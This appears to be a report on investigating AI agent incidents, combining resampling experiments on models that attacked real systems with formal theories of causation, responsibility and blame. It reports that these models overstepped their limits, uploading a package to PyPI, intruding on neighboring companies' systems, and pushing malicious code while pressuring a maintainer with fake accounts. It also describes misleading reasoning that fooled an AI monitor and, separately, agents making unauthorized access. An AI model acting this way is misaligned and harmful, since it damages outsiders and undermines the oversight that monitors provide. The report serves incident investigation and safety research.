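In another experiment, investigators asked Mythos 5 a direct question at many points in the run. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero after the first compaction, then jumped to about 40% after the second. Because the last two changes coincided with compactions, the shortened prompt may have influenced the answers as much as anything the model had found on the internet. Investigators could not have examined that possibility with only the commands and tool outputs.

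Neither experiment shows that the misreading led to the upload. To test that, the investigators had to change the evidence and see whether the model's actions changed.

### Changing the evidence

Anthropic resampled five turns from each of two points in the run. At action 58 the model was still exploring what it could reach, and at action 67 it was about to commit to the upload. The investigators edited the preceding tool output, or inserted a new one, to add signs that the environment was either the real internet or a simulation, such as real or fake certificate information.

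At action 67, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of resamples without the signs of a real system and about 88% with them. But the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. At action 58, that share ranged from 74% to 89%, with no significant difference between the conditions. If the model had been attacking because it was confident that the target was simulated, weakening that confidence should have reduced the attacks.

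That is good evidence against the July explanation as a general account of how Mythos 5 behaves at these points, but weaker evidence about the original run. The probability of necessity is the probability that the lack of clearer evidence was necessary for the original action. Under Tian and Pearl's formula, a rate of 45% both with and without the clearer evidence is compatible with any value from 0 to 1. The value would be 1 if the clearer evidence stopped every attack that would otherwise have happened and provoked an equal number of new ones. That is implausible because a sign that a target is real should not provoke an attack, and if it never does, the probability of necessity is 0.

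The result was different when the investigators added a line stating outright that the address was a "live host on the public internet" and not a replica. The model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of resamples it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Because the upload rate by the original route was zero, Tian and Pearl's formula gives a probability of necessity of 1. On these estimates, the model would not have uploaded the package by that route if it had received such a statement.

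A weaker form of the July explanation therefore survives, because certainty that the internet was real would have stopped Mythos 5 from taking its original route. But tool outputs rarely state that the internet is real, so the absence of such a statement is a poor candidate for a cause under Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations by how normal they are. Mythos 5 was dangerous at these points because it was ready to go ahead when the target might be real, a general tendency that resampling can measure.

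### Reminding the model of its task

None of the original prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic therefore resampled Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions, adding a user message that limited the task to the hosts, services and accounts named in it. The last column gives the probability, calculated with Tian and Pearl's formula, that the absence of this message was necessary for the model to continue.

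| Position of the reminder | Resamples in which the model stopped | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% | |
| Last item in the prompt | 90% | 0.90 |
| One turn earlier | 55% | 0.55 |
| Two turns earlier | 45% | 0.45 |
| Three turns earlier | 40% | 0.40 |

The formula gives a single value here instead of a range because the model continued in every resample without a reminder, so any resample that stopped with a reminder would have continued without it.

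Whether a reminder would have prevented the harm therefore depends on where in the prompt it appeared. In July, Anthropic thought that the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The later experiment makes that less certain for a long run. A limit given at the start would have been hundreds of turns old by the time Mythos 5 published the package, and a few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken a limit. But an early limit might have kept the model from starting on that course, and an experiment that begins partway through a run cannot test that.

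### A decision to stop that rarely recurred

The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that it was a replica, and broke into a neighboring company's system. At action 1,238, it recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope, and ended the attack. In July, Anthropic noted that this was the newest of the three models and the only one to stop by itself. It cited the stop as a reason for "cautious optimism" but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

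When Anthropic resampled up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of resamples. When the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, it never stopped. The probability of necessity is again 1, so on these estimates the real name was a but-for cause of the stop in the original run. But because the model usually carried on after seeing the same name, it would be wrong to predict that it generally stops when it recognizes a real company.

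The model might still have stopped later. If it had a 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, independent of earlier stretches, it would have stopped within 500 actions about 94% of the time. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

In a further experiment, the investigators changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up in every resample within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The harness's lack of a way out was therefore probably a cause of the attack. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, in which the model had a way out that did not work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but a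 misconfigured harness kept it running.

### Real is not the same as permitted

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company, so a false belief that it was in a simulation cannot explain its attack. Anthropic tested other possible influences by changing the run and resampling it. In the unmodified run, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of resamples. Adding a domain registration record for a business several years old left the rate at about 67%. A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

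This model's attack depended on whether it had permission, not on whether the target was real. An investigator who tested only realism would have concluded that nothing in the evidence affected the attack. Halpern and Hitchcock's warning about choosing variables therefore applies to experiments as well as logs. The chain of thought did not point to permission either, since the model questioned its authorization in only 1.5% of re-runs.

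### Records and limits

| Experiment | Records it needed |
|---|---|
| Judge each tool output by itself | Full text of every output |
| Question the model partway through | Whole prompt at that step, including compacted text |
| Change the evidence and resample | Prompt, tool descriptions, and access to the same model |
| Offer the model a way out | Original instructions and the step at which the target failed |

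Anthropic could meet the last requirement for resampling because it owns the models. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, but outsiders also need access to the model to repeat the experiments.

Nobody could return PyPI or the affected companies' systems to their earlier state, so in resamples longer than one turn, another Claude model invented the tool replies. Anthropic warns that this may have produced unrepresentative behavior. Each resample's prompt also included the model's earlier misconduct, so the model may have continued a pattern it would not have started. AI graders classified most of the results, and researchers could not check all of them. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so in both conditions. The probabilities of necessity calculated above depend on absolute rates, so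 they are less certain than comparative findings, such as the finding that a recent reminder works better than an old one.

The experiments also do not show why Mythos 5 had these tendencies. Anthropic searched the model's training for an explanation and found no single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning occurred during training but did not become more common as it went on, so the training tasks did not seem to reward them consistently.

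Developers can also re-run training if they have saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model from partway through. Anthropic started from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training and trained another version on a wider range of alignment tasks, such as impossible ones in which the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, this version's reasoning averaged about 2.8 in test scenarios, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the misconduct. The comparison supports a general claim about training and bias, but nobody has resampled the PyPI run with the retrained version, so we don't know whether it would have published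 the package.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains the project into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

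AISI first listed several contributing factors, including open internet access, persistence and a hard task. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had also led the agent, Mythos 5, to wrongly believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the permitted scope. But the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the misconfiguration could not explain every case. At that stage, AISI was unsure when the agent had realized that it was acting in the real world.

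The agent's reasoning did not clearly show whether it thought the environment was simulated. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage concluding that "GitHub", the website that hosted the project, "is genuinely real". The agent then still treated the developers as part of the exercise. A single variable for "the environment is simulated" cannot represent that combination, so an investigator needs separate variables for the website and the people on it.

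Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the transcript up to just before the model submitted the malicious code and compacted it into a summary, using the original evaluation's process. The summary misleadingly called real people "personas", so they replaced such words in every version of the experiment. They also added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model resumed its task from the edited summary, while a simulator without internet access supplied the tool replies. They ran 25 resamples at each of nine levels of clarification.

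Mythos 5 continued the attack in every resample, even with all 16 clarifications. The misleading words correspond to the wrong label in the deleted-database incident. In the replication, correcting them did not change the action, which is the equivalent of M = 1. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the model in 22 of 25 resamples. As with Opus 4.7, a prohibition had much more influence than facts about the target.

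Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model about the attack without letting it resume the task. With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it frequently still attacked when left to work. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar gap. The gap depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed the gap.

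The experiment shares a weakness with Anthropic's. The edited summary still described the harmful actions the agent had already taken and listed a malicious code change among its next steps, so some of the persistence may come from following an existing plan. This is a bigger problem for predicting what Mythos 5 would do from a fresh start than for explaining the incident, in which the agent did have such a plan.

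Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios to find out what models do in a wider range of situations. These too began with a summary of earlier work, but the summary described failed attempts at the challenge. Anthropic had tested some of the same models in its own simulated exercise, which could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | Took any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
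|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than the other models in both tests, but for Mythos 5.1 the two rates differ by a factor of about 100. Anthropic also counted actions such as faking an identity or deceiving a person, and its automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct. Rates like these are useful for comparing models within one test, but they are not estimates of how often a model would attack in ordinary use.

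### Why newer models attacked less

Investigators can also test a counterfactual by giving the same transcript to a different model. When Anthropic resampled the turn after action 67 of the PyPI run, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But in another incident, at the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbors, Opus 5 almost never declined. A newer model might therefore have prevented one incident and not the other.

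The improvement may come from better training, or newer models may more often recognize a test of their conduct and behave well for that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs in the 100 scenarios, while later Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. The researchers could not confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment rather than this awareness.

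Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's investigation, covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs that included unsanctioned actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the newer models' behavior. Anthropic had suggested in September that changes in training were reducing biased reasoning, and its retrained version of Mythos 5 supports that. But the retraining experiment measured conduct in simulated tests, so awareness of being evaluated could still be part of the explanation.

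To resolve this, someone would have to vary a model's awareness of being tested while keeping its training the same, or build a test that the models cannot distinguish from real work. More detailed logs of the July incidents would not resolve it, because the question is about general causes in models that were not involved in those incidents.

### Chain of thought as evidence

Järviniemi and colleagues call chain-of-thought analysis "crucial in enabling us to analyse and understand this incident at all". Investigators used the reasoning text to find where Mythos 5 settled on the PyPI plan, so they knew where to begin resampling. They also drew from it the hypothesis that Mythos 5 carried out the attacks because it believed it was in a simulation, which they could then test in experiments.

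Reasoning text can also affect what a model does next, because the model reads it before acting. Anthropic demonstrated this with the research model by inserting an opening sentence into its reasoning at the point where it had originally stopped. The model stopped in every resample after a sentence stating that the situation was real, and continued in every resample after one stating that it was a simulation. It stopped in 14% of resamples after a neutral sentence, compared with 5.5% with no inserted sentence. A line of reasoning can therefore cause an action even if it does not accurately explain why the model acted, so re-running a step without the original reasoning changes the conditions being tested.

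A summary of the agent's reasoning is not an adequate substitute for the original. Some providers show users a summary written by a second model. When Järviniemi and colleagues used summarized reasoning in their replications, 15% to 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue the task, as did the original incident transcript. The researchers interpret these passages as refusals by the summarizing model. An investigator with only the summaries might conclude that the agent had objected to the attack and gone ahead anyway.

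Even the full text may omit what influenced an action. Anthropic cites tests of Mythos 5 and a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues as evidence that models do not always write down everything that affects their behavior. In AISI's replications, models wrote explicit reasoning about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. When such reasoning is missing, the model may not have considered the harm, or it may have considered it without writing it down.

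The text may also contain a justification that the model produced because it was already going to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, 90% of Mythos 5's answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep one. All the invalid arguments the researchers observed favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Ordinary confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction.

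Questioning the model further does not solve the problem, because its answers are also model output. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when investigators told it the answer was a private note that the operators would not read. When investigators asked why it was continuing despite the harm it had acknowledged as possible, it withdrew the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. These inconsistencies show that at least some of the answers were unreliable, but not which ones. Anthropic found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

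Misleading reasoning can also affect automated investigators. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when the transcript included the model's chain of thought, which led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. But in the research model's incident, the monitor would probably have caught the harm only because the model's reasoning described it. It is better to keep the reasoning and assess the actions both with and without it.

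Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity, so the evidence they provide does not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic used one tool that translates this activity into short descriptions. These descriptions contained signs that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5's reasoning described it as simulated. Anthropic also used a tool that measures how closely the model's activity resembles that which usually precedes a given word. It detected traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that treated the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

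Anthropic considers these results suggestive but inconclusive. The first tool can invent descriptions, and some descriptions have innocent explanations. "Building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text the model was writing. A comparison with the research model provides somewhat stronger evidence. The tool repeatedly described rationalization in 10 of 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway. It found no reliable sign of rationalization in answers where the model acknowledged a real target and stopped. But a sign of doubt inside the model does not show that the doubt affected the action. Testing that would require changing the internal activity and observing what the model did.

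In the deleted-database example, suppose the trace includes the reasoning "orders has the label test, so it is safe to delete". This is a good reason to suspect that the wrong label led to the command, but the investigator still has to correct the label and resample. If the rate of harm stays at 80% instead of falling to 30% as it did earlier, the probability that the wrong label was necessary for the harm is at most 0.25, even though the label appears in the trace as the reason for the deletion.

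## How are responsibility and blame divided, and what must be known about the approver?

The Halpern-Pearl definition sorts events into causes and non-causes, and the database deletion had several causes. A company deciding what to change, or whether to discipline anyone, also wants to know how much each cause mattered and what each person could have known. Formal theories call the first question responsibility and the second blame. Assessing blame requires evidence about people, and the six-line log contains almost none.

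### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned causation into a scale from 0 to 1. An event that is not a cause scores 0. A cause scores

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depends on the event. Their standard example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each vote for the winner scores 1, because changing it would have changed the result. If the winner gets all 11, five other voters must switch before any single vote matters, so each vote scores 1/6.

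In the five-variable model of the deleted database, the model's command and the wrong label each score 1, because the data would have survived if either had been absent. The loss depends on the permission rule only if we first change Dana's acceptance to a refusal, so k is 1 and the rule scores 1/2. Her acceptance scores 1/2 for the same reason. The four scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

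The scores change if the log shows which permission released the command. The variables R and H represent this information. If the gate applied rule 7 immediately, Dana's acceptance is not a cause and scores 0. The rule scores 1 because the loss depends on it when H is held at its actual value of 0, and holding a variable at its actual value does not count as a change. Chockler and Halpern get the same result for Suzy, whose rock breaks the bottle before Billy's reaches it. Her throw scores 1/2 in the simple model and 1 when the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle.

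They have a reservation about the second figure, because holding H at 0 means imagining that the rule was off, that Dana accepted, and that the gate ignored her. If we exclude that situation as unreasonable, we also have to change her acceptance, and the rule's score returns to 1/2. Their introduction gives Suzy 1/2, the answer under this restriction.

Halpern's lecture slides *Actual Causality* use a later formula based on his 2015 definition of cause. The score is 1/k, where k is the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed. For the rule-first gate, the cause is P and the fixed variable is H, so k is 2 and the rule scores 1/2.

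| Event | Five-variable model, either formula | Rule released the command, 2004 formula | Rule released the command, later formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, wrong label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M, delete command | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P, permission rule | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, acceptance | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas lower Dana's score from 1/2 to 0 once the log shows that the rule acted first. They give the rule different scores because only the later formula counts a fact we hold fixed. No record could resolve that difference, so anyone who publishes such a score should say which formula they used.

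According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the degree of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively. Halpern reports the same from online experiments with voting scenarios, but adds that people's judgments also depend on what is normal and on prior probabilities.

The scale is less suitable for assigning penalties, because redundancy lowers everyone's score. If any one of ten people can release a command and all ten approve it, each approval scores only 1/10. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use this property to measure fault tolerance, since low scores mean that no single component is critical. For permissions, the property is a drawback, because each additional person who can approve a harmful command makes it easier to release and reduces the responsibility of everyone who approved it.

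The formula also counts every change equally, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using weights where that seems wrong. If a porch would collapse under either of two loads, one of 900 pounds and one of 100, the formula gives each person who left a load a responsibility of 1/2. Weighting by pounds gives them 0.9 and 0.1. An investigator could give a rule that covers every database more weight than a single click, but would have to defend the choice of weights.

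### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Nobody has all the facts when deciding, so Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew before acting. For each situation s that the party considered possible, we multiply its probability by the responsibility the action would carry there, then add up the results:

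blame = Σ Pr(s) × responsibility in s

Suppose Dana thought there was a 5% chance that "orders" was a production database, and that if it was, her acceptance would carry a responsibility of 1/2. Her degree of blame is 0.05 × 1/2, or 0.025. If the screen had shown the true target and she had been 95% sure that it was production, her degree of blame would be 0.95 × 1/2, or 0.475, which is 19 times greater for the same click and the same consequences.

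The 1/2 in this calculation depends on what Dana believed about the gate. Her acceptance has a responsibility of 0 with a rule-first gate, 1 with a person-first gate, and 1/2 with a gate that gives neither permission priority. If she considered the three equally likely, the average is also 1/2. But an approver who receives a request may reasonably assume that an answer is needed. If Dana believed that no rule had matched, her acceptance would have a responsibility of 1, and her blame would double to 0.05 or 0.95. If the screen had shown that rule 7 had already released the command, her blame would be 0 however sure she was about the target.

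Dana's degree of blame does not depend on what the gate actually did. With the rule-first gate, the database had been deleted about half a minute before she answered, so her acceptance did not cause the deletion. Her degree of blame can still be 0.475 because she believed, when she clicked, that she was probably helping to delete live data.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. When the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In a case closer to Dana's, Suzy thinks the bottle may already be broken when she throws. She considers four situations equally likely, in which her responsibility would be 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is the average, 5/8.

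Halpern applies the same idea to two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only the larger polluter caused the deaths. Under reasonable assumptions, the smaller one still gets some blame because it did not know how much the other would dump.

Blame can be calculated from the beliefs a person had before acting, the beliefs the person should have had, or the beliefs the person has afterward. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have considered each of these relevant. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if calculated from what the doctor believed, but high if calculated from what the medical literature and a blood pressure test would have shown.

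Hindsight can change the figure considerably. In another of their examples, spraying a cornfield raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before spraying, the farmer's expected responsibility is 0.1 and the expected damage is $30. Once the neighbor has a cold, the farmer's degree of blame for it is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. If spraying never prevents a cold, 1/3 is also the probability of necessity, (0.3 − 0.2)/0.3.

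Dana will therefore already know the outcome when an investigator interviews her after the loss. To establish what she believed at 09:14, the investigator needs evidence created at that time, above all a record of what her screen showed.

### Alternatives, costs and intentions

A person can expect a bad outcome and still have had no better option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), therefore compare the chosen action with each alternative. If a is the action taken and a′ an alternative, they first calculate how much more likely the action made the outcome:

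δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

They then reduce this difference if the alternative would have cost more. With c for cost, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The modeler chooses N, a number larger than any of the costs. A very large N makes costs almost irrelevant. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives. The allowance for cost explains why we don't usually blame a man who could have saved a stranger only by giving up his own life.

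Suppose Dana was 95% sure that the target was production and that a refusal would have stopped the command. Then δ is 0.95. If refusing would have delayed the engineer by an hour, with a cost of 2 on a scale where N is 10, Dana's blameworthiness relative to refusing is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. If she could instead have held the command for ten seconds while she checked the server address, at almost no cost, the figure rises to nearly 0.95. The investigator therefore needs to know what else Dana could have done and how much effort it would have taken.

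If Dana knew that rule 7 would release the command whatever she answered, her blameworthiness falls to 0, because refusing would not have made the loss less likely. For the same facts and beliefs, Chockler and Halpern's formula still gives her a degree of blame of 0.475 if the gate gave neither permission priority.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) identifies the source of such disagreements. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach concerns whether a person failed to minimize the probability of the outcome, while a rival approach concerns whether the person failed to minimize the probability of causing it. Dana could not have made the loss less likely, but she could have avoided being one of its causes by refusing. Whether she had a duty to refuse anyway is a moral question that a company could answer in advance by telling approvers to judge each request as if nothing else would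 stop it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes use the probabilities a person should have had instead of the person's own. They would do this for a driver who has had several beers and sincerely believes that an accident is unlikely, or for a lazy doctor who hasn't read the warning that came with a drug. The probabilities Dana should have had depend on her training, her instructions and any information she could easily have looked up.

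They treat intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. Under their definition, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people toward one is fully blameworthy for that one death but does not intend it, because the point was to save the five. Dana only wanted to clear the request from her queue, so she would presumably have accepted it even if it had no effect on the company's orders, whereas a saboteur would not have. The investigator can't test what Dana would have done and has to rely on messages, earlier decisions and possible motives.

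### Dividing blame within a group

Considering each person's options separately can leave nobody with much blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each was justifiably sure that the others would overfish, each has low blameworthiness, because restraint by one would have changed little. Dana and whoever wrote rule 7 can make the same excuse about each other. But if we treat the fishermen as a single agent, that agent could have prevented the collapse, and its blameworthiness is close to 1.

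Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend the definition to groups and then divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. One of their axioms requires the members' shares to add up to the group's total. Another requires that if a member contributes more to every group's blameworthiness in one scenario than in another, that member's share is larger in the first scenario. They show that their axioms allow only one way to divide the total, the Shapley value, which economists use to divide the benefits or costs of a joint project.

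For a yes-or-no outcome, we can calculate the Shapley value by imagining that the parties correct their behavior one at a time, in every possible order. A party's share is the fraction of orders in which its correction prevents the harm. With only the rule's author and Dana, the second correction always saves the database, so each has a share of 1/2. If the group's blameworthiness is 0.95, each gets 0.475.

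We can also include the person who maintains the registry. Correcting the label is enough to save the database, so the maintainer's correction is decisive in four of the six orders, and the rule's author and Dana are decisive in one each. The table also shows the Banzhaf index, a related measure that counts combinations of other parties instead of orders, and the Shapley shares with the AI model as a fourth party.

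| Party | Degree of responsibility, five-variable model | Banzhaf index, three parties | Shapley share, three parties | Shapley share, model included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry maintainer | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| Rule's author | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Dana | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| AI model | 1 | | | 5/12 |

Including the model halves Dana's Shapley share, even though she did nothing differently, because the shares must add up to 1. A company that prefers the Shapley value therefore has to decide who counts as a party before calculating the shares. Dana's degree of responsibility, however, stays the same no matter how many other causes we list.

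This Shapley calculation also gives the same result for all three gates. The database survives if both permissions are missing and is lost if only one is, whether the gate waits for the rule, the person or neither. Dana therefore gets the same share whether her answer released the command or arrived after the deletion. An investigator who uses this method does not need a record of which permission took effect, but does need to know what every combination of parties could have done. To calculate degree of responsibility, the investigator needs to know the path the command took rather than the options people had.

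Some methods are designed for agents that act many times. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) divides blame for a team's average performance, so it can show which agent usually lowers that performance but not which agent was responsible for a particular loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a particular run. In the basic version of their approach, an agent's responsibility is the number of its actions in a cause, divided by the total number of actions that must change to prevent the outcome.

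Suppose Dana had created rule 7 herself the previous week by answering "Yes, and don't ask again". Both parts of the joint cause would then be her actions, so her responsibility in the five-variable model would be 2/2 instead of 1/2. A log that recorded only the rule's number would not show that she created it.

Under the basic version, an agent can reduce its responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that need to change. In the earlier example, the agent would have tried again at step 6, so we have to change two actions. Only one of them belongs to the cause, so the agent's responsibility is 1/2. An agent that would not have tried again would get 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose methods that prevent this. In their card-game simulations, correcting the counterintuitive causes found by older definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112%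 in total, depending on the method.

If the noise in a run is unknown, Triantafyllou and Radanovic draw many possible contexts that fit the evidence and average the responsibilities across them. In each context, the wrong label is either necessary for the harm or not a cause of it, so its average responsibility equals the probability of necessity.

### Can a model or a tool be to blame?

Degree of responsibility applies to anything a variable can represent, so a registry can have a responsibility of 1. It has no degree of blame, because blame depends on beliefs about possible situations and a registry has no beliefs. Chockler and Halpern discuss a child who pokes a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's responsibility is 1, but his blame may be 0. A faulty tool can likewise be responsible without being to blame, so investigators look for blame in whoever made, maintained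 or relied on it.

A language model is a harder case. It processes evidence about its situation and can give probabilities when asked, but the tests of Mythos 5 showed that those answers are weak evidence of what influenced its actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's method also assumes an agent that maximizes a known utility function, and nobody can write one down for a deployed language model.

An investigator can avoid these problems by calculating blame from the probabilities that the prompt justified. If the registry's reply contained only the label "test", a reasonable reader would have given "production" a low probability. If it also contained a warning about live connections, that probability should have been much higher, which would raise the model's degree of blame. This figure can help a developer judge how badly the model used its information, but it does not show that the model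 deserves punishment. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgment seems to require.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, warns against blaming the model instead of the company behind it. He discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that calling the agents "rogue" treats their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. In his view, builders and deployers remain responsible for maintaining limits even if they did not anticipate the particular action. In the Shapley example, this would mean reassigning the model's 5/12 share to the people who trained, deployed and configured it.

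### What to record about the approver

The line "approver dana: accept" is enough for the five-variable model and for very little else in these calculations.

| What to record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| The exact screen Dana saw | What she could believe about the target |
| Relevant facts the system had but did not show | What she should have known, and who left it out |
| Whether the screen mentioned a matching rule | Whether she thought that her answer mattered |
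| Times of display, opening, decision and execution | How long she looked, and whether the data still existed |
| Number of other requests and duties | How costly it was to check |
| Available options and authority | Whether she could hold, narrow or stop the command |
| Training and written instructions | Which beliefs and precautions to expect of her |
| Earlier refusals and what followed | Whether another refusal would have worked |
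| Who created the rule, when and how | Whether the same person gave both permissions |

A saved copy of the screen is better than a reconstruction, because later versions of the software may display the same request differently. The copy should include any summary of the command and show who or what wrote it. If the model wrote the summary, Dana was relying on the same model she was supposed to check, as Anthropic's AI monitor did in the PyPI incident.

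The record of Dana's answer needs several timestamps. In the example log, the request closed 32 seconds after the command. She may have read the request for half a minute, or opened it after half a minute and accepted at once. If the database was already gone when she opened the request, reading it carefully could not have prevented the loss.

The outcomes of an approver's earlier refusals show whether refusing again could have made a difference. Suppose Dana had refused three similar requests that month, and each time a manager overruled her or the agent found another route. Another refusal would have done little to prevent the loss, so her blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition would be low, even though a record of only her final click would make her look careless.

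The approver may also be an organization that decides whether a whole project continues. According to Singh, OpenAI's security responders noticed weeks before the Hugging Face breach that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. When heavy agent activity later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline. The people leading that response did not know about the message board. After they fixed a vulnerability and tightened access, the evaluation resumed and the agents set up a message board again.

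The later responders deserve little blame if judged by what they knew, and more if judged by what the company knew. To judge by either standard, an investigator needs to know which team had which facts when the evaluation resumed. Singh recommends that OpenAI record the evidence and reasons for any decision to restart, and that its safety team have the authority to withhold approval. Even a very full trace of the agents can leave out the decisions of the people supervising them. Singh notes that METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work, but the agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's own investigation process worked.

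### How carefully do people approve?

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show that they approve carelessly. Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten dangerous commands. At that rate, users would refuse 70 prompts, which could include all ten dangerous commands or none. To measure errors, a company needs to know which requests were dangerous. It could, for example, insert harmless test requests that look dangerous and count how many of them users approve.

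Approvers may be more likely to miss dangerous requests when such requests are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. An approver who sees one harmful request in several hundred prompts is in a similar position, though the percentages may not apply because reading a command differs from searching an image.

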